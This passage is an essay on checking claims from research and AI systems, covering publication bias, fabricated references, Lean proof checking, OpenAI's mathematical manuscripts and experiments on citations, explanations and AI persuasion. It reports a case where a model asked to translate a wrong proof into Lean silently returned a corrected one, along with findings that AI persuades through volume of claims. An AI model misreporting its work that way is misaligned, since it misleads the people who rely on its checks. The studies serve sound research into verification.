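Even a thorough search of published studies misses the unpublished ones. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the FDA's files. The agency considered 38 of the 74 trials in its records (51%) positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Among the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 3 were published as negative. An assistant that had read every published trial would have found that 48 out of 51, or 94%, appeared to have positive results.

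### Deciding the plan before seeing the results

*Preregistration* means publicly recording a study's hypothesis and its planned outcome measures and analysis before collecting the data. It makes missing studies visible, because a registered trial stays on record even if its results are never reported. It also stops a team from measuring 20 unrelated outcomes and reporting only the best one, which would carry the same 64% chance of a false success as the system that picks from 20 studies.

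Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials of heart treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when trial registration became normal, reported a significant benefit on their main outcome (57%), compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain all of this large drop.

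Before they read any results, systematic reviewers write a protocol that fixes the question, the databases, the search terms and the rules for including a study. They often register it, and in the finished review they report how many studies they found, how many they excluded and why. If a reviewer drops an inconvenient trial, readers can check whether the protocol's rules excluded it.

An AI system could follow this kind of protocol. Software can log each search and each document as the system opens it, and this log is much more dependable than the model's later account of what it did. The log will show which studies the system opened but left out, though not why the model preferred one study to another.

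### Repetition and outside criticism

A second study can greatly change the probability that a hypothesis is true. After one significant result, the hypothesis with a 10% prior has a 64% chance of being true. If an independent team repeats the study with the same power and also gets a significant result, the probability rises to 97%, but if the second result is not significant, it falls to 27%.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 psychology studies. About 97% of the originals had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because the second study may have missed a real effect or differed in some way that mattered. But someone who had cited the original papers accurately would still have passed on many doubtful claims.

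Outside critics can also catch errors that have nothing to do with chance. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. This was useful, and the mathematics was presumably fine, but the claim that GPT-5 had solved the problems was false.

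### References to papers that don't exist

Peer reviewers are supposed to supply some of this criticism, but many don't look closely at references. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) surveyed 94 researchers. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Among all 94 respondents, 41.5% admitted to pasting reference entries without checking them.

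The same study looked for the consequences in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, published between 2020 and 2025. Software searched for the title of each of the papers' 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530 that it couldn't match. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these by hand. More than half were real papers, and others were websites or similar sources. That left 739 invalid references, 603 of which nobody could trace. The other 136 had incorrect titles or other details.

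These 739 references are only about one in 3,000, but they appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The share of papers with at least one averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and was 1.61% in 2025. The timing suggests that language models caused much of the rise, though the data can't prove it. People were making such mistakes before ChatGPT existed. For example, 16 of the papers cite the same paper under the wrong title, probably because a website's "cite" button supplied it. Some untraceable references may also be to real documents that no database lists. But the software compared only titles, so it would have missed a real title with invented authors.

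Other counts are similar. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, or about 1% of all accepted papers. Xu and colleagues also mention an analysis of computational linguistics conferences that found hundreds of invented references.

They then asked 13 models to list references in 40 areas of computer science, and separately to judge the validity of each of 100 references, half of which were valid.

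| Model | References it listed that were invalid | Correct judgments out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 35 |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 27 |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% | 34 |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9% | 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 32 |
| ERNIE 4.5 (21B) | 71.9% | 56 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | 78.6% | 47 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% | 32 |
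| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 41 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% | 48 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them. The test was also artificial, because the models had to provide 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, whereas an author usually wants one for a particular sentence. Web search made no consistent difference, but the researchers ran it through another company's service and warn that it may not have worked like the developers' own search tools.

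The models scored 38% on average at judging references, below the 50% or so expected from guessing. Either they accepted invalid references more often than real ones, or some answers counted as wrong because software couldn't read them. Some of the "invalid" references were also real papers with a garbled title, which a model might recognise and accept. ERNIE got the best score by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. These results give no reason to rely on a model's judgement of whether a paper exists, though I wouldn't conclude from them that models are always worse than chance at this.

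A database lookup is a better check. In *CiteLLM*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model writes the search terms and ranks the results, but every reference comes from a public archive of papers. In a small test with 40 sentences, all of its references were real, compared with 74% of those from ChatGPT with internet access. A real paper may still fail to support the sentence, but the writer can read it to check.

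### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematics offers the purest kind of justification, because a valid proof establishes its theorem whoever or whatever wrote it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A simple theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, would go through it like this:

1. Somebody states the theorem in Lean's language: if $a=2m$ and $b=2n$ for some whole numbers $m$ and $n$, then $a+b=2k$ for some whole number $k$.
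2. A person or a model writes a proof: let $k=m+n$, since $2m+2n=2(m+n)$.
3. Lean expands this into a complete chain of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and theorems already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

Users have to trust Lean's kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine, but they don't have to trust the proof's author. They still need to check that the proof adds no axioms and doesn't contain the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing step.

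Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Its standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, which is convenient for programmers but can surprise a mathematician who forgets it. Contradictory conditions are a worse problem. For example, anything can be proved about patients who weigh both under 60 kg and over 80 kg, because no such patients exist.

People can also disagree about whether a correct formal statement amounts to the announced result. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Once the Lean code was public, the physicist Peter Woit argued in a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, that it established only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of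 the problem explicitly excludes. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole enterprise, and the physicists whom OpenAI asked to assess the proof took a more favourable view. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this disagreement, because a proof of the weaker statement would also pass every check.

The proof that Lean checks may also differ from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the true statement that $x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0$ whenever $x\ge -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x=0$, but the original expression is 1 there. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

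The paper reports a similar mismatch in a much more important proof. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an internal model had solved another Millennium Prize problem by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version. In one step, the written proof says that controlling $m$ derivatives of a certain function requires $m+4$ derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem requires $m+5$, so it is a weaker result. Another estimate differs between the two versions in both its content and its proof.

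Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but anyone reusing a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

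They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, and that this task is even harder than predicting whether any given computer program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version, as they did themselves.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same internal model, in 372 groups of related results. According to its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about how hard certain problems are for computers.

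A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, leaving 719. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. A faithful Lean version would have failed at the wrong sign, but a model might have corrected the sign in Lean and left the error in the paper, as with the cubic.

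Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported on 29 November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

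Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A sound Lean proof establishes a theorem no matter how many other attempts failed, whereas one significant study in 20 is evidence against an effect. But for the unchecked results, the number of attempts matters much as it does in statistics. If the model had written flawed proofs for 3,000 of the problems and OpenAI's own checks had missed 1% of them, 30 false results would have been released.

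Other researchers can't easily repeat the work either. OpenAI has given figures for the computing power, but it hasn't named the model or published the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose both. Being unable to repeat the work matters less for a proof than for an experiment, but nobody outside the company can measure how often the model's proofs are right.

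Checking the manuscripts by hand will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The quality of the writing varies. One mathematician called some of the texts AI slop, while another noticed that the ones he read cited earlier work better. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof could assure him that the result was true, but he still wouldn't know why.

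## Do citations and arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Lean can check a proof, but most of what AI systems write has no equivalent checker. A person has to decide whether to accept the answer, usually with some reasoning and a few citations to go on. To find out whether these help, researchers can compare how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones:

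$$\text{gap}=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

Someone who accepts everything has a gap of zero, and so does someone who rejects everything. Someone who always judges correctly has a gap of 100 percentage points.

Suppose doctors accept 70% of an assistant's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which is a gap of 30 points. Its developer then adds citations, and the doctors accept 85% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. The gap is still 30 points, so the citations have persuaded the doctors without informing them. (The likelihood ratio, which divides the two rates instead of subtracting them, falls from 1.75 to 1.55.)

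The doctors' accuracy may rise anyway. If every question has two possible answers, a doctor who rejects a wrong one gets the question right, and the results look like this:

| Share of the assistant's answers that are right | Doctors' accuracy without citations | Doctors' accuracy with citations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 77% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 30% | 63% | 57% |

Doctors with a good assistant become 9 points more accurate simply because they copy its answers more often. A study that reports only accuracy therefore can't show whether citations helped anyone spot a mistake.

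### Early experiments with explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. They chose questions on which the AI system was about as accurate as people, and they paid bonuses that nobody could earn by copying its answers.

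On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer. Explanations, even those written by a person, did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the system's preferred answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations mostly made people agree with the system more.

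Experiments in medicine gave similar results. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. The study also tested whether clinicians would notice the bias if they saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. With those images, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that an AI system raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding image explanations brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further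 gain.

These explanations may not have covered what people wanted to know. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (Ferreira and Monteiro, 2021) discusses an earlier project on chest X-rays in which doctors often wanted a justification based on information outside the image, such as the patient's history or how common a diagnosis is.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Its example is a program that reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, people have to solve the maze themselves or trust the program. If the program draws the path, they can follow it in seconds and see whether it goes through a wall. They can do this even if the path doesn't reflect how the program solved the maze.

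Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they thought the explanation made the answer easy to verify, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. People with AI also did better in three of the other 24 cases, but in those three they did so even when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, presumably knowing how each study had turned out.

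Checking an explanation can also expose a mistake without showing what the right answer is. If a program draws a path through a maze and the path crosses a wall, the program has made a mistake, but the maze may still have another way out. A doctor who finds that one of an assistant's reasons for recommending 2.5 mg of apixaban is false still has to work out the right dose.

### Sources compared with explanations

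Like the path through the maze, a citation to a reliable source seems to make an answer much easier to check than highlighted words do. Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), tested this with 308 American adults. Each answered eight yes-or-no style questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though nobody told the participants. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table counts an answer as accepted if the participant gave the same one.

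| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Some gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions seemed more plausible than the right ones, so the changes between rows matter more than the gaps themselves.

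Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which widened the gap between the two acceptance rates by 16 points. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers don't report that difference as significant. Adding an explanation to the sources mostly cancelled the sources' benefit on wrong answers.

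This is the best evidence here that citations can inform people, but the conditions were favourable. The sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of finding that Theta was wrong. Even so, people with sources accepted 68% of the wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, people were also more confident in their own answers with sources than without (5.43 versus 4.92 on a seven-point scale).

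Explanations did help in one situation, when an explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this, and participants did better with them than with the consistent ones. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The result fits Fok and Weld's theory, because anyone can check that claim by dividing the first population by the second.

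### Trusting citations without opening them

Citations can also make an answer look better to people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Some saw links that software had found by searching for the chatbot's answer, while others saw random links from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

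After adjusting for differences between participants, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, random citations may have had no effect. When people had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. But they checked only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and checking meant only hovering over a link to see its address. The experiment didn't record which answers were correct, so it can't show how citations affected the gap in trust between right and wrong answers.

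Other studies also found that people seldom look at sources. Kim's participants opened one in 22% to 28% of tasks. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports rates below 25% for every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest, with users hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%. In ordinary web browsing, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI-written summary. They ended their browsing session on 26% of those pages, compared with 16% of pages without a summary. The study was observational, so part of that difference may come from the kinds of questions that produce summaries.

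People who don't open an answer's sources can judge it only by whether it has any, which is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers about the news and was right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources less often (84.7%) but was right more often (93.7%).

One reason people don't check sources is that it takes time. In Kim's experiment, sources added an average of 11 seconds to questions that Theta answered correctly and 30 seconds to those it got wrong. People clicked on sources in only about 28% of these tasks. If those who clicked accounted for all the extra time, a check would have taken around 40 seconds for a right answer and nearly two minutes for a wrong one.

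A rough calculation shows when such a check is worthwhile. Suppose one answer in 20 is wrong, and a two-minute check catches 80% of the mistakes. A user who checks everything spends

$$\frac{2}{0.05\times0.8}=50\text{ minutes}$$

for each mistake caught. That is a good use of time if the mistake is a dangerous dose, but not if it is the release date of a film. If a better display reduced the check to 20 seconds without missing more mistakes, the cost would fall to about 8 minutes.

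### Doctors and law students

Doctors know more than the people in these online experiments and have stronger reasons to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions like this:

1. The doctor chose an answer alone.
2. An assistant built on Llama-4 Scout showed its own answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted.
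3. The doctor judged whether each passage supported the assistant's answer.
4. The doctor kept or changed the original answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 mistakes and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The table covers the cases in which either the doctor or the assistant was initially right and the other was wrong.

| Doctor's judgment of the citations | Switched to the assistant's right answer | Gave up their own right answer when the assistant was wrong | Gap (points) |
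|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 11.7 |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) | 26.0 |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 17 of 48 (35.4%) | 28.9 |

The doctors saw support for 71% of the right answers in these cases and 48% of the wrong ones, so their judgments about support were informative. That is why the gap for all cases is larger than the gap in either of the other rows. But when doctors thought a passage supported the assistant, they gave up their own right answers almost as readily as their wrong ones.

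We can't tell from this experiment whether the citations misled the doctors, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and no group saw the answers without citations. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing the assistant's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

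The doctors may have trusted the assistant too little overall. The paper's counts imply that it was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so a doctor who copied every answer would probably have beaten the doctors' 82.6% average. That wouldn't justify copying it in a clinic, because the researchers used only questions for which the assistant had judged its retrieved evidence sufficient, and exam questions are much more clear-cut than real cases.

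Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in 2025 with upper-level law students. Some used Vincent AI, a research tool that answers from legal sources and cites them, some used OpenAI's o1-preview, and some worked without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. o1-preview introduced some invented material, while students with Vincent produced about as much of it as those without AI. The Vincent result is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show whether the citations helped students reject wrong answers or whether Vincent gave them fewer wrong answers to begin with.

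### When AI argues with people

A reader can take their time over a cited answer, but in a live conversation claims may arrive faster than anyone could check them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

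The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further still. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

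The AI models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the models to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion ($R^2=0.89$), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% ($R^2=0.75$).

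People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

So an AI system's success at persuading people is no evidence that its claims are true. But the study doesn't show that people accept false answers as readily as true ones. It measured attitudes to policies and donations to charity, which have no correct answers. The researchers also didn't assign some people to hear accurate claims and others inaccurate ones, so other differences between persuaders may have hidden an effect of accuracy. And the study had no opponent to challenge false claims, as there is when developers use debate to train models.

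Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Designs that make checking easier

Showing the relevant passage beside a claim can make the claim easier to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes chatbot citations that open a panel with excerpts from the cited page, but the researchers used this design as an interview prompt and didn't measure its effect on accuracy.

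Some evidence supports a similar design in data analysis. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), clicking a citation opened a window with the steps and results behind a claim. In one experiment, people rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with computer code or no explanation. Together, these results suggest that the citations widen the gap between people's accuracy ratings for correct and incorrect claims. The researchers think people found the steps easier to use than the code, which contained much of the same information.

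However, the dermatologists also had the relevant sentences highlighted, and some still saw support for wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, but they haven't tested this.

The layout of sources can change how people read without necessarily improving their judgment. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people who had to click to expand each source did so about four times on average while writing an essay. They read in more frequent bouts than people with other layouts but cited about as many sources.

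Another approach is to show people evidence for and against each option. Tim Miller, who wrote the 2018 survey on explanation, proposed a version of this in 2023 called "evaluative AI". For the 82-year-old man who weighs 75 kg, the program would show the doctor evidence on both doses before the doctor chose, instead of recommending one. It would list his age as a reason for 2.5 mg, and it would list as a reason against it that he meets only one criterion when that dose requires two.

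Bansal and colleagues tested something close to this by highlighting the evidence for the system's two most likely answers. In a pilot study, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations with this design than when only one answer's evidence was highlighted, but it also helped them less when the system was right. In the main study, overall accuracy was about the same with either design. When a third design showed the opposing evidence only for answers the system was unsure of, people agreed with those answers less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. These experiments still gave people a recommendation, so they don't fully test Miller's idea. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they weren't given a direct answer, but they often took longer and their choices didn't reliably improve overall.

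Showing the system's uncertainty has had mixed results too. *PaperTrail* cites two laboratory studies in which it reduced overreliance or helped people catch errors, but also research in which marking uncertain words had the same drawbacks as removing the answer. In Bansal's experiments, people who saw confidence scores did better than people working alone, but no group saw the recommendations without the scores, so the improvement can't be attributed to the scores alone. The scores also have to be accurate. The review classifier's confidence scores were a poor guide to its accuracy until the researchers corrected them.

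People seem to need someone to tell them when an assistant is wrong before they learn to distrust it, and a doctor who prescribes apixaban seldom gets such clear feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models gave people consistently unhelpful advice. In the final rounds without feedback, the models still changed the minds of people who had started out unsure 89% of the time, and of those who had started out confident 44% of the time. Reliance fell to about chance only when people started out confident and also received feedback that the advice was bad.
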